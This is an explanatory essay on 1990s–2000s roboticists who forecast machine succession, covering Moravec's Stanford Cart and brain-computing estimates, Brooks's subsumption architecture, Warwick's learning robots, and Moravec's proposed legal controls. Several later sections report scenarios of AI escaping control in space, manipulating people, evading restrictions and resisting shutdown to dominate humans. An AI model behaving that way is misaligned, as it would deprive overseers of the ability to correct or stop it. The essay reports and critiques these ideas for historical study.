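# Roboticists who feared machine succession in the 1990s and early 2000s

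## Three roboticists and the robots they built

Machine succession is the replacement of humans by intelligent machines as the dominant form of intelligence on Earth. The idea is old in fiction, but between the late 1980s and the early 2000s a few people who built robots began presenting it to the public as a forecast. They disagreed about what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh thought of the machines as humanity's heirs and was pleased at the prospect. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading in England thought they would be our masters, and proposed that people wire themselves to computers before it was too late. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expected people to take so much machinery into their bodies that the distinction between humans and machines would fade. A fourth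 researcher, Hugo de Garis, expected people to fight a war over whether to build machines more intelligent than themselves.

Moravec, Warwick and Brooks made their cases mainly in six books for general readers:

- 1988: Moravec, *Mind Children*. The title is Moravec's name for intelligent machines seen as humanity's offspring.
- 1997: Warwick, *March of the Machines*, the warning that machines would come to dominate people.
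- 1999: Moravec, *Robot*, a fuller timetable for the same succession.
- 2000: Warwick, *QI*, on what intelligence is and how to compare it across people, animals and machines.
- 2002: Brooks, *Flesh and Machines*, the case for a merger.
- 2002: Warwick, *I, Cyborg*, a memoir of having electronics implanted in the arm.

*March of the Machines* also circulated in a slightly revised edition titled *In the Mind of the Machine*, which Andrew (1999) reviewed.

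The terms "cybernetics" and "cyborg" recur in these books. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and Warwick's department at Reading was named after it. A cyborg is a person with working machine parts joined to the body or nervous system.

All three men wrote with the authority of engineers, so it matters what their own machines could do. When they were forming their views, their laboratory robots could cross a room or circle a pen with few collisions. Each man had used a different approach to achieve this.

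### Moravec: a map from camera images

Moravec was born in Austria in 1948 and spent nine years at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, finishing a doctorate there in 1980. He then moved to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where he wrote both of his books.

His doctoral robot was the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform about a metre square with a television camera on top. A radio link sent the camera's pictures to a mainframe computer, which sent back commands to steer and drive. Moravec (1983) described a typical run in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*. Someone first parked the Cart in front of a wall of carefully painted spots so that a program could measure the lens's distortion, then drove it by hand to an obstacle course littered with debris and gave the program a destination, for instance 50 metres forward and 20 to the right. The program then had to drive the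 Cart there without human help.

The robot began by sliding its camera sideways along a 52-centimetre track and taking nine pictures, one every 6.5 centimetres. In the middle picture, a routine picked out about 30 small patches that would be easy to find again. Corners worked better than blank walls or plain edges, where one stretch looks like the next. Another routine then searched for each patch in the other eight pictures, starting with small, blurred copies of them and moving to sharper ones as it narrowed down the location.

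The distance to each patch followed from how far it had shifted between pictures, because near things shift more than far things when a camera moves sideways. If the camera moves a distance *b*, and *f* is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels, then a patch that shifts by *s* pixels lies at a distance

*Z = f × b / s*.

The track had to be long so that small matching errors would not badly distort the computed distance. For example, if *f* is 250 pixels, a chair leg 5 metres away shifts by 26 pixels over the full 52 centimetres. If the matching routine is wrong by one pixel and measures 25, the computed distance is 5.2 metres, which does no harm. Over a single 6.5-centimetre step, the same chair leg shifts by only 3.25 pixels, and a one-pixel error puts it at 7.2 metres.

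Matching errors were often much worse than one pixel, because the routine sometimes chose the wrong patch altogether. Moravec's program therefore combined distance estimates from all 36 pairs that nine pictures make, giving more weight to widely spaced pairs and to good matches. Correct estimates clustered around one value while the wrong ones scattered. Two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough to outweigh the mistakes, and the program dropped the patch if the estimates showed no clear peak.

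The Cart then rolled forward about a metre, stopped, and took nine more pictures. It followed commands too imprecisely for the program to assume it had moved as instructed, so the program found the old patches in the new pictures and worked out the Cart's movement from their apparent shift. It also checked the patches against one another. The distance between two fixed points in a room should not change when the Cart moves, so if a point's distances to most of the others had changed, it was probably a false match and the program deleted it. This typically left 10 to 20 reliable points.

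The resulting map was sparse. It represented chairs and boxes only as clouds of points, each point with a margin of uncertainty. To plan a route, the program flattened the points into circles on the floor and treated the Cart as a circle 3 metres across. Moravec compared the best path to a string laid loosely between the obstacles and then pulled tight. He acknowledged that this method was adequate only if the program found enough points on every nearby object. The program could fail to detect a smooth, plain surface.

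The Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre. It completed several indoor courses of 20 metres, each with three or four swerves round obstacles, in about five hours apiece. Cyberneticzoo's *Stanford Cart* recounts the best-known of these runs, in 1979, when the Cart crossed a room full of chairs without human help. It lost track of its position about every 20 metres, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*. (MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, the unit in which Moravec would later compare computers with brains. Cyberneticzoo puts the mainframe at 2.5 MIPS rather than 1.) Moravec (1980) reported in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot* that an outdoor run went less well than the indoor ones.

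Moravec argued in 1983 that solving the problems of a roving robot one at a time was one of the best ways to reach general artificial intelligence, so he could see even a cart that took five hours to cross a room as an early step. He noted that imaging eyes and large brains had evolved in animals that first became highly mobile, and he thought this was no coincidence. A moving machine encounters such varied scenes, he reasoned, that its programmers have to find general methods, whereas special tricks work well for a fixed robot arm.

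At Carnegie Mellon in the mid-1980s, he and his colleague Alberto Elfes began using a different kind of map. They divided the space around a robot into a grid of small cells, and the computer stored the probability that each cell was occupied. Each sensor reading raised or lowered the probabilities of the cells it covered. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell starts at even odds, and a sonar echo arrives that is three times as likely if the cell is full as if it is empty. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, independent echo of the same kind makes them 9 to 1, or 90%, and a contrary reading of equal strength brings them back to 75%. The Cart's program had only one chance to keep or discard each point. With a grid, many poor readings could combine into a good map, which could also show where space was empty.

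In *Caution! Robot Vehicle!*, a chapter preview for the second book, Moravec (1998) set a Cart map from 1979 beside a grid map from 1997. Each was made from about 40 images, but the old map is a sparse scatter of points and the new one is a dense three-dimensional grid, so much of the gain presumably came from how the computer processed the images.

Moravec (1995) wrote in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* that the best robots of the time cost as much as houses and had insect-like intelligence. Carnegie Mellon had by then produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. No robot could see and pick up the pieces on a real board as well as an ordinary person. The first robots with cameras and arms, at the end of the 1960s, had needed hours to find and lift a few blocks from a table, and had often failed. Moravec argued that because our ancestors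 had hundreds of millions of years of practice at seeing and moving, and perhaps a hundred thousand at abstract reasoning, the skills that feel easiest to us are the hardest to copy.

### Brooks: layers without a map

Brooks saw the Cart at work up close. In his thesis acknowledgements, Moravec thanked "Rod Brooks" for helping with most aspects of the work over its last two years, especially in the exhausting final weeks before the laboratory moved in 1979. He guessed that without this help his doctorate might have taken ten years.

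Brooks, an Australian born in 1954, earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984. He later directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

Gat (1998) recalled in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into three parts: one to sense the world and build a model of it, one to plan using the model, and one to carry out the plan. The Cart fits that description. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected to this design on practical grounds. Information passes along a chain from the sensors to the motors, so nothing works until every link exists, and changing one link tends to force changes in its neighbours.

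Brooks instead divided the problem by what the robot should be able to do. He listed eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7. A robot at level 0 avoids touching things. At level 1 it wanders without hitting them, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. At level 3 it builds a map and plans routes, and at level 4 it notices changes in its surroundings. At level 5 it reasons about identifiable objects, at level 6 it plans changes to its surroundings, and at level 7 it adjusts those plans to suit how objects behave.

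Brooks's method is to build a complete robot that manages level 0, debug it thoroughly, and never change that part again. The next layer, added on top, can read the data passing through the layer below and replace some of it with its own. When the upper layer produces no output, or produces it too late, the lower layer carries on as before. Brooks named this a subsumption architecture, because higher layers subsume the roles of lower ones. It grew into behaviour-based robotics, the broader practice of building robots from layered sensing-and-acting routines without a detailed internal map.

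Each layer consists of small modules joined by wires. In 1986 a single computer simulated all the modules and wires, and building the design in custom chips was a long-term goal. Each module is a simple program with a few states (sixteen were more than enough for any module Brooks had written) that reacts to the latest message on its input wires. The modules share no memory and do not confirm that messages have arrived, and messages often got lost. A wire from a higher layer can inhibit a lower module's output, blocking it for a set time, or suppress its input, replacing the usual message with another.

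Allen, Brooks's first robot of this kind, was a cylinder about 43 centimetres across and 76 high. It had three wheels that steered together, a ring of twelve sonar range-finders and two cameras.

At level 0, one module turns the sonar echoes into a rough chart of what lies in each direction. If the chart shows something directly ahead, a second module sends a halt signal. Under Brooks's rule, a third treats every detected object as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. In an invented example, a box 1 metre in front pushes backwards with strength 1 and a desk 2 metres to the right pushes left with strength ¼, so the total points almost straight back, about 14 degrees towards the left. If the total is large enough, a fourth module makes the robot turn and drive a short way in that direction. With only this layer switched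 on, Allen found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people working together could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

Level 1 adds two modules that let Allen roam. One generates a new random heading about every ten seconds. The other combines that heading with the push already computed at level 0, so that the robot goes roughly in that direction while steering around obstacles. The combined command replaces level 0's simpler command to move away.

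Level 2 gives the robot's wandering a direction. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, one module blocks the random headings and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Another turns the chosen corridor into a goal, defined by an angle and a distance, and sends headings to the level 1 module that avoids obstacles. That module has no information about goals and treats the new headings exactly as it treated the random ones, so if someone steps into the robot's path, the robot makes a detour and still reaches its goal. A further module adds up the distances measured at the wheels. When the total is close enough to the goal, the layer stops sending headings and the robot goes back to wandering.

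Sometimes the sonar was wrong and the chosen goal lay behind a wall. Allen would then drive up to the wall and stop where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out. No module could diagnose the problem, but after a few seconds the module that detected idleness started a new search, and the robot left in another direction. An observer might well have thought it had given up and decided to try something else. Brooks had anticipated this in his design principles, where he remarked that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may be in the eye of the observer.

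Under this design, Allen kept no lasting map of the room, so it could not return to a place or plan a way round a dead end. It estimated its position from its wheels alone and could not detect when they slipped. When readings from different sensors conflicted, no part of the system resolved the conflict. Level 2 was still unfinished in 1986, and a sonar routine replaced the stereo vision meant to find corridors, which was not ready. Levels 3 to 7, which contain most of what anyone would recognise as thought, existed only in outline. Brooks had also not yet rejected maps, and in the same article he called map-making "of crucial importance" for a robot that was to do useful work among people.

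In exchange, Brooks got a robot that was fast and could cope with moving objects. Allen hit nothing over several hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room, although Brooks conceded that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, a later conversation on the website Edge, he contrasted Allen with the few other mobile robots of the day, which assumed that nothing around them would move, computed for fifteen minutes, advanced a couple of feet and computed again. The Cart worked in almost the same way. Brooks remembered that when he presented the work in France, two senior roboticists at the back of the room asked each other why this young man was throwing away his career. By the time of the conversation, many laboratories had adopted his layers for the lowest level of control and kept a conventional planner on top, but Brooks wanted to do without the planner.

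Brooks told Edge that Allen's system ran on a tiny processor on board, but that recollection is wrong, or at least simplified. Like the Cart, Allen did most of its processing off the robot. Brooks had written in 1986 that this took place on a Lisp machine (a large workstation of the period) connected to the robot by radio.

### Warwick: robots that learned not to hit walls

Warwick was born in Coventry in 1954. He told Abram (2019), in *Professor Kevin Warwick*, that he left school at sixteen and worked for six years as a telephone apprentice and technician before going to university. He earned a doctorate at Imperial College London and joined the University of Reading in the late 1980s.

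His best-known robots were the Seven Dwarfs, three-wheeled machines about 15 centimetres long and 600 grams in weight. Goldbaum, in *Robot Teachers*, compared them to a child's remote-control car, but the Reading group stressed that they had no remote control. Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995), in *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*, called their machines autonomous because they had no radio control and no cable to outside power or computing. The Dwarfs were more autonomous in this narrow sense than the Cart or Allen, because a small robot with a small task can carry all the computing it needs.

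In Goldbaum's account, each Dwarf had four ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance by echo, and two built-in rules. Iain Goodhew, a doctoral student at Reading, described the rules as saying that it is good to go forward and good to move away from objects. Warwick's group left the robots to learn everything else by trial and error, including what to do when a wall came close, which Brooks had worked out in advance for Allen.

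Kelly, Keating and Warwick (1997), in *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots*, described the method as reinforcement learning with sets of fuzzy automata. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and repeats those that score well. An automaton here is a short table for one kind of situation, such as "object close on the right", that gives a probability for each possible action. "Fuzzy" means that situations overlap, so an object at middling distance counts partly as near and partly as far, and both tables affect the choice of action.

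A single update shows how little machinery this takes. The rule below is a standard one for learning automata and the numbers are illustrative; neither comes from a Reading paper. Suppose the robot has an object close on its right and four possible actions: forward, left, right and back. At the start each has a probability of 0.25. It happens to pick left, and the next echo shows more open space, which counts as a success. With a learning rate *a* of 0.2, the probability of the successful action rises by a fifth of the distance that separates it from certainty:

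*p(left) = 0.25 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.40*.

Each of the other three probabilities falls by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.20, so the four still add up to 1. The next time the robot is in that situation, the probability that it turns left is 0.40 instead of 0.25. After ten successes and no failures, that probability is about 0.92, and anyone watching would say the robot has learned to turn away from things on its right.

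The robot has learned perhaps a few dozen numbers. People chose the situations, the actions and the definition of success, and the robot filled in the table. In *Dynamic automata for mobile robot learning* (2005), Ashdown and Mitchell, also at Reading, reported complaints that the group's fixed choice of automata was arbitrary, and they tried to have the robots adjust it as they went along. They also described the task, moving about while avoiding obstacles, as simple.

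Over several generations, the Dwarfs acquired other habits. They followed one another about, and Salon's *Professor cyborg* describes them copying a leader that had already learned not to bump into walls. They also looked for a recharging station when they needed one. Retellings tended to embellish this. Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants*, for example, has Warwick's machines finding an electricity socket and plugging themselves in. Robots had been able to recharge themselves for decades. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec mentioned the turtle-like robots that cyberneticists built after the Second World War, which found their own way to recharging plugs.

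### The lesson from Reading to Buffalo

The demonstration that made the Dwarfs famous linked two of them across the Atlantic. Bashful was in Reading, and Happy was in a small enclosure with cardboard walls at the University at Buffalo in New York. Each exchanged radio signals with a computer in its own laboratory, and the computers passed the data over the internet. Bashful learned to move around without hitting things and then taught Happy. The two were then to swap roles. Switching a robot off erased what it had learned, so the pupil could start from nothing.

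Goldbaum, who worked for Buffalo's news service, described Happy's turn as pupil. The robot stood still while it received the information, then began to move erratically, and was soon moving around without hitting the walls. Then it started bumping into them, because either the floor was slippery or its wheels had picked up dust. Moments later it slowed down, which the organisers took as a sign that it was adapting to the change. Mohammed Safiuddin, the Buffalo professor involved, compared it to a baby learning to walk and called the result "a very simple form of intelligence".

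The event almost certainly took place on Friday 15 November 1996, though published dates for it range over two years. Goldbaum wrote in the University at Buffalo Reporter (1996), published on Thursday 21 November, that it had happened "on Friday". Stronger evidence comes from *Re: the robot scenario*, a mailing-list message that Blanco-Losada (1996) sent on the morning of Saturday 16 November. It copied out a Reuters report from the day before, which also gives the day as Friday. University at Buffalo's press release *Classroom Spans The Globe As Robots Learn A Lesson Via The Internet* (1996) is dated 19 September 1996 and has the same opening joke as Goldbaum's article. It may have announced a planned run, or its date in the archive may be a mistake. Salon's 1999 article placed the event in 1998, and could have confused it with Warwick's first arm implant, which took place that year.

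Warwick told the reporters in Reading that this was "a major breakthrough for machinekind" and the first time one robot had programmed another. He also told them that machines could have apocalyptic consequences for humanity in fifteen to twenty years. David Keating, who had started the research programme six years earlier and had the idea for the internet link, said more modestly that the group wanted to show that computers could learn as people do, by passing on what they had learned.

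The publicity had a real result behind it. In their paper the following year, Kelly and colleagues compared a robot that received another robot's experiences with one that did not, and the first learned faster and more reliably. But the teaching robot had no model of its pupil and nothing to explain. It supplied data that the pupil could use because the Reading group had built both robots and programmed them to learn in the same way. The internet allowed the robots to share this data over a distance. Safiuddin presented the link's simplicity as an advantage, pointing out that it needed no extraordinary hardware or software.

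In *The race to control the robot*, Warwick (2000) told teachers about a robot that two Reading undergraduates had built to run a half-marathon. It was supposed to follow an infra-red transmitter on Warwick's belt, but race day was very sunny, and the sun is also a strong source of infra-red. The robot followed Warwick for a while, then veered towards the sun and crashed into the kerb. Warwick told the story as a joke and to show how much students learn from failure.

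Andrew, who thought the book's warning worth taking seriously but its timing premature, noted that Warwick acknowledged an "enormous gulf" between his robots and the machines he was warning about. Andrew still saw a point in building the Dwarfs, because someone who simulates a robot in software can easily assume, without noticing, that every floor is even and every object alike. Working with a physical robot, whose wheels gather dust, soon exposes such assumptions. By 1999 Warwick was describing the Buffalo experiment to Salon as "a fairly simple demonstration" and laughing about its place in the *Guinness Book of Records*. He thought it critical that the robots had learned and adapted, and so were not merely doing what someone had programmed them to do.

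## Why Moravec was calm about being replaced

Moravec tried to measure the gap between the robots of the time and the machines Warwick feared, and he estimated that computers would be powerful enough to match a human brain by about 2040. He argued that competition would make it very hard for anyone to stop the development of intelligent machines, and that people would be able to retire on the wealth robots produced. He also saw the machines as our children, and thought we should therefore be glad when they surpass us.

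### From the retina to 2040

No one could directly measure how much computing a brain does, so Moravec started from the retina in *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, 1999). The retina's nerve circuits detect edges and movement, as robot vision programs must also do. Moravec could therefore ask how many computer instructions would replace a known piece of nerve tissue.

The circuits cover about a million tiny regions of the image, and each region checks for an edge or a movement about ten times a second. Moravec knew from experience that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each check. That gives

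*1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS*.

The circuits weigh about 0.02 grams and the whole brain about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much. If the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina, matching it takes

*75,000 × 1,000 MIPS = 75 million MIPS*.

Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The retina figure came out of years of engineering, but the scaling by weight is closer to a guess, and Moravec claimed only a coarse estimate. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) multiplied the same retina figure by 10,000, which gave an estimate of the brain's power ten times lower than the 1999 version. Errors of this size matter less than one might expect, because computers were improving exponentially. A tenfold error amounts to a little over three doublings of computer power, and a thousandfold error to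 only ten.

To date his forecast, Moravec judged that a typical personal computer of 1999 was a million times too weak, a gap of about twenty doublings. He reported that the computing power available for a given price had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Twenty doublings would take 40 years at the slowest of these rates and 20 at the fastest. Moravec wrote that 30 or 40 years would be enough "at the present pace", although his rate for the 1990s implies only 20. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and robots more intelligent than people well before 2050.

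He had given an earlier date in *Mind Children*. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, reports that the book's graph showed computers reaching the brain's processing power around 2028. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu about an interview Moravec gave that year, reports that he spent months in libraries preparing the graph. He worked out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous hundred years, from clerks with pen and paper to silicon chips.

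Many of Moravec's colleagues thought machine intelligence depended entirely on finding the right program. John McCarthy, who supervised his doctorate at Stanford, believed that a 1960s mainframe running at 1 MIPS could be as intelligent as a person once someone had found the right principles. Moravec, whose years with the slow Stanford Cart gave him good reason to doubt McCarthy, estimated at the time that it would take ten million times as much computing power. According to 虎嗅网, he said this disagreement was his main reason for writing books for the public.

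Moravec expected programmers to repeat the course of animal evolution, with each increase in computer power allowing a new kind of robot. The table combines his 1999 figures for computing power with the decades he gave in 1993.

| Robot generation | Comparable animal | Computing power | Decade | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | 2000–2010 | Carries out simple chores from a program |
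| Second | Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | 2010–2020 | Learns from its successes and failures |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million MIPS | 2020–2030 | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million MIPS | 2030–2040 | Reasons and generalises |

He also said it would count against his view if robots one day had enough computer power to match a whole brain but still lacked some animal or human skill. That would mean brains have an ability that computers don't, and he saw no evidence of one.

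### Competition and a pension for everyone

The retina calculation gives a date by which people could build such machines, but people might still decide not to. In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec called their development "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, because every step towards them would probably benefit whoever made, sold or used the result. In the *Scientific American* article, he imagined companies starting with warehouse vehicles and small robot vacuum cleaners, then using the income from each product to develop the next, first cleaning robots with arms and later larger machines that could do almost any household chore. A company that stopped would presumably lose its customers to one that carried on.

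This is a good argument that no single company can stop the process, but a weaker one that governments acting together can't. In his own plans for the mid-twenty-first century, Moravec assumes that voters can impose strict rules on the world's most powerful companies. If they can do that once the machines are superhuman, they could presumably have slowed the process earlier, when it was easier.

The plans are most detailed in Moravec's 1993 essay. He expected shorter working hours to help for a while as robots took over human jobs, but eventually the average working day would have to fall almost to zero. People could try to earn a living by serving and entertaining one another. But a service economy, Moravec wrote, depends on customers who earn their money in farming and manufacturing, and robots in those industries would spend nothing on amusements. Money would pile up with the owners, and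 in the extreme case robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

Moravec did not think a majority of voters would put up with this. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. He also suggested that the government could use the existing Social Security system by taxing robot companies, paying the money out as pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He liked the word "pension" because he was describing the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

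Moravec thought people would enjoy being replaced. Hunter-gatherers in a good climate could find several days' food in an afternoon, so he believed our tribal past had prepared us to be idle rich. His modern examples were the Gulf oil states, where foreign labour did the work he expected robots to do, and prosperous, cautious Switzerland. These examples suggest that people can live contentedly on other people's work, but they offer little evidence about whether people can stay in charge of workers far more intelligent than themselves.

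Moravec relied on law to keep robots under human control. Robots would have no vote, and he saw little wrong with keeping them in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build a robot to enjoy its role. A fully automated company would have a powerful reasoning system to plan its actions and a much simpler system to judge which outcomes were desirable. People would write the law into the simpler system. He imagined something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, but far longer, perhaps the entire body of corporate law with weightings to settle conflicts between clauses.

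According to Moravec, a company designed this way would not want to cheat, although it might find "creative interpretations" of its laws until people had tuned them. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, repeated the scheme and its safeguards. Accident or human malice could still produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence, so the law would require other companies to suppress it together, by force if necessary. Competition rules would make companies split up if they grew too large.

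Moravec mentioned two further effects that would weaken the scheme. Companies would compete for customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology, and end up steering people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Yet the scheme relies on those same people's votes to control the companies. He also expected communities that taxed too heavily to drive companies away and lose the revenue, so the competition that makes robots so hard to stop would also limit the pensions.

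### Why a parent should be glad

Moravec wrote in the synopsis of *Robot* that intelligent machines would displace people from essential roles and could then, "rather quickly", displace us from existence. He was less alarmed by this than many because he considered the machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". He thought we should give them every advantage and bow out when we could no longer contribute. In 1987 he looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, 2026).

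Machines have none of our genes, so Moravec needed a broader idea of descent. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) describes a DNA tape of about a billion carefully chosen bits that controls how a human being is built. Evolution found those bits, then produced nervous systems that could learn. Moravec called learning "a faster kind of evolution", which stores its information in the connections between cells. On this view, genes are one of several ways to pass information to the next generation, and a machine that inherits our knowledge and culture is as much a descendant as a grandchild is.

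This premise best explains why Moravec was calm. The forecast itself is neutral, because someone can accept every number in the retina calculation and still be horrified. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reacted that way. Moravec recalled in 2026 that they had once debated the subject in Germany, and that Weizenbaum, with the audience plainly on his side, had described the prospect as the genocide of biological humans. 虎嗅网 reports that Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts for ever. But no person lives for ever either, and that is no defence to a charge of murder. To answer Weizenbaum, Moravec has to claim that the part of humanity worth caring about survives in the machines.

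He also offered individuals a way to survive. In *Mind Children* he had speculated about replacing every part of a person's body and brain with something better. People might also upload their minds, copying them from the brain into a computer. If either worked, people could join their successors. This would make succession easier to accept, but Moravec's 1993 essay attached severe conditions to joining them. Anyone who became a machine, or enhanced themselves beyond broad human limits, would have to give up the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment and complete freedom in space. More advanced minds might absorb those who left it too late, which Moravec said could be "routine".

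It is also unclear whether an upload would be the same person. Brooks was among those who doubted the idea. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks whether an upload that destroys the original brain is survival or reproduction. If it is reproduction, the upload is one more child, and the hope for individuals also depends on the parent argument.

### What the children would have to inherit

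Knowledge is the easiest thing to pass on. A machine could know all of human science and history without caring about anything people care about, and few parents would take much comfort in such an heir. Parents who are glad to see a child surpass them usually expect the child to share some of their values and not to harm them. They have reasons to expect this of human children, who have the same kinds of feelings as their parents, depend on adults for years, and grow up among people about as strong as they are. None of this is automatically true of a machine, so its makers would have to supply a substitute.

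Moravec's main substitute, the built-in law, applies only to some of the machines. In the synopsis, he distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to support them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human control, and wrote that the future belongs to the wild ones. A child who looks after elderly parents may well inherit their house, but in Moravec's future the machines that look after us are servants designed to like serving, and our heirs are other machines with no obligations to us. A comfortable retirement would therefore give us no assurance about the machines that succeed us.

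The 1993 essay explains how tame machines would become wild. Voters would heavily tax large, dangerous facilities on Earth, so companies, which would need them for research, would move them into space. A company might send a small "seed" to an asteroid, where it would use local material and sunlight to grow into a full research station. If the company then went bankrupt, the station would carry on without customers, taxes or owners. Its built-in laws would rarely apply, and it could redesign itself without asking human voters. The taxes meant to keep people safe and pay their pensions would therefore help create this danger.

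Moravec described the same danger to the journalist Charles Platt for a 1995 article in *Wired*. In the extracts in Elon University's database of predictions, he calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The article adds that this leaves Earth's "retirement community of pampered humans" with a big problem, as machines plunder the local materials to make more machines. Moravec told Platt that everything would depend on how people created the machines. He said that crafting them and the corporate laws that control them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does", and that the best minds of the twenty-first century would work on it. He was therefore confident of a happy retirement only if people did this difficult job well.

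In the 1993 essay, Moravec proposed that reputation could replace the laws once they had lapsed. He argued that superintelligences would live for a very long time and remember billions of others, so trustworthy ones would find it much easier than cheats to trade and form partnerships. He also expected former companies to keep much of their corporate law and former humans to stay decent, asking why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. The reputation argument is plausible for beings that have something to offer one another, but it gives them much less reason to be kind to people on Earth, who by then would have almost nothing to trade.

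It is also unclear whether the heirs would keep what they inherited. Moravec supposed that each would have a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, which would serve as both its DNA and its moral code. Over time, the constitutions that worked best would spread and the others would die out. But this selection would favour whatever helped an heir survive and multiply in space. That might include human decency, but Moravec gave no strong reason to think it would.

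Moravec's comparison of humanity to an ageing parent has other difficulties. Most parents die of old age or illness and their children outlive them, but if machines displace us from existence, they cause our deaths. Humanity also already has heirs in its own children. A couple who are content to grow old and die usually still want their grandchildren to have a place in the world. The comparison leaves out these younger humans, who would spend their whole lives in retirement.

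### Moravec in 2026

A few years after *Robot* came out, Moravec stopped giving talks and concentrated on Seegrid, an industrial robot company he had co-founded. In 2026 he told the interviewer, whose magazine Handley identifies as *New York*, that he had grown tired of trying to persuade people. By then he was 77, retired, seriously ill and living in Pennsylvania, where he spent much of the day discussing nuclear power and starship designs with ChatGPT.

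Moravec thought his forecast had held up well. 虎嗅网 quotes him as saying that we are broadly on track and that it will not take long, and Handley reports him saying that progress has been even faster than expected. The claim is fair, at least for computer power. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* describes his 1988 forecast as ten trillion operations a second for $1,000 by the 2030s, and calls it "remarkably accurate". Home computer graphics cards already perform tens of trillions of simple arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite the instructions Moravec was counting.

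His dates for robots look worse. In 1999 he hoped that by 2010 there would be a person-sized machine that could do almost any simple chore, but no such machine was in ordinary homes by then. He correctly described a low vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a house and return to a dock to recharge and empty itself. That also took longer than he had hoped, and he told the interviewer that his current robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected in the 1980s.

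Moravec was also surprised that language models learned to write, program and reason well while robots were still clumsy. He had expected machines to see and move like animals first and to reason like people last. Language models are neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data without anyone programming each skill. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on such networks down the corridor from Moravec at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec had not taken them seriously. He had compared them to the bamboo control towers of a cargo cult, which copy the look of an airport without making any planes land.

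This mistake affects much more than the timetable, because Moravec's scheme of built-in laws depends on people deciding every detail of a machine's motives and writing it into the program. He now accepts that nobody can specify a neural network's motives in this way. According to 虎嗅网, he said that the way these networks get round restrictions already shows that the approach will not work very well, and that we will have to make way for them regardless. Language models arguably have a better claim to be our cultural descendants than the robots he imagined, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but there may be less to guarantee that they will treat us well.

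Moravec has given up much of his case for a secure retirement for humanity, but he is still calm about the outcome. Neither the promise of control nor the hope of living on as a machine seems ever to have been what reassured him. He said that even in the 1990s he had not expected to live long enough to upload his mind, and that he no longer wants to because it sounds uncomfortable and a bit painful.

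## Warwick's 1997 argument that machines would come to dominate people

Warwick expected much the same machines as Moravec but never shared his view of them as our children. He wanted to know how they would treat us, and his closest evidence was how we treat animals.

Warwick raised this possibility in public well before his book came out. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995), an Independent article dated 11 September 1995, covered his talk to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He was fairly careful at that stage, saying that machines could begin to take over by the end of the 21st century and that "it would be crazy to say it can't happen".

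By 1997 he was much surer. Century published *March of the Machines* on 6 March, and the next day, Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, told readers of Times Higher Education that "before long our reign will come to an end". He did not number the steps of his argument, but the article and the book contain six premises:

1. People dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent species on it.
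2. Machines can become far more intelligent than people, because a machine or a network can keep growing and a brain cannot. Machine intelligence need not resemble ours, and machines need not be conscious.
3. Commercial and military competition pushes people to give machines control over more and more.
4. Some machines will acquire a drive to survive, and those machines will resist anyone who tries to switch them off.
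5. People will come to depend on machines so heavily that they could not afford to switch them off anyway.
6. A dominant species cannot be relied on to treat less intelligent ones well, as our own treatment of animals shows.

Warwick concluded that machines will dominate people and treat them as people now treat animals. Near the end of the book he wrote that "we will rapidly become merely an insignificant historical dot".

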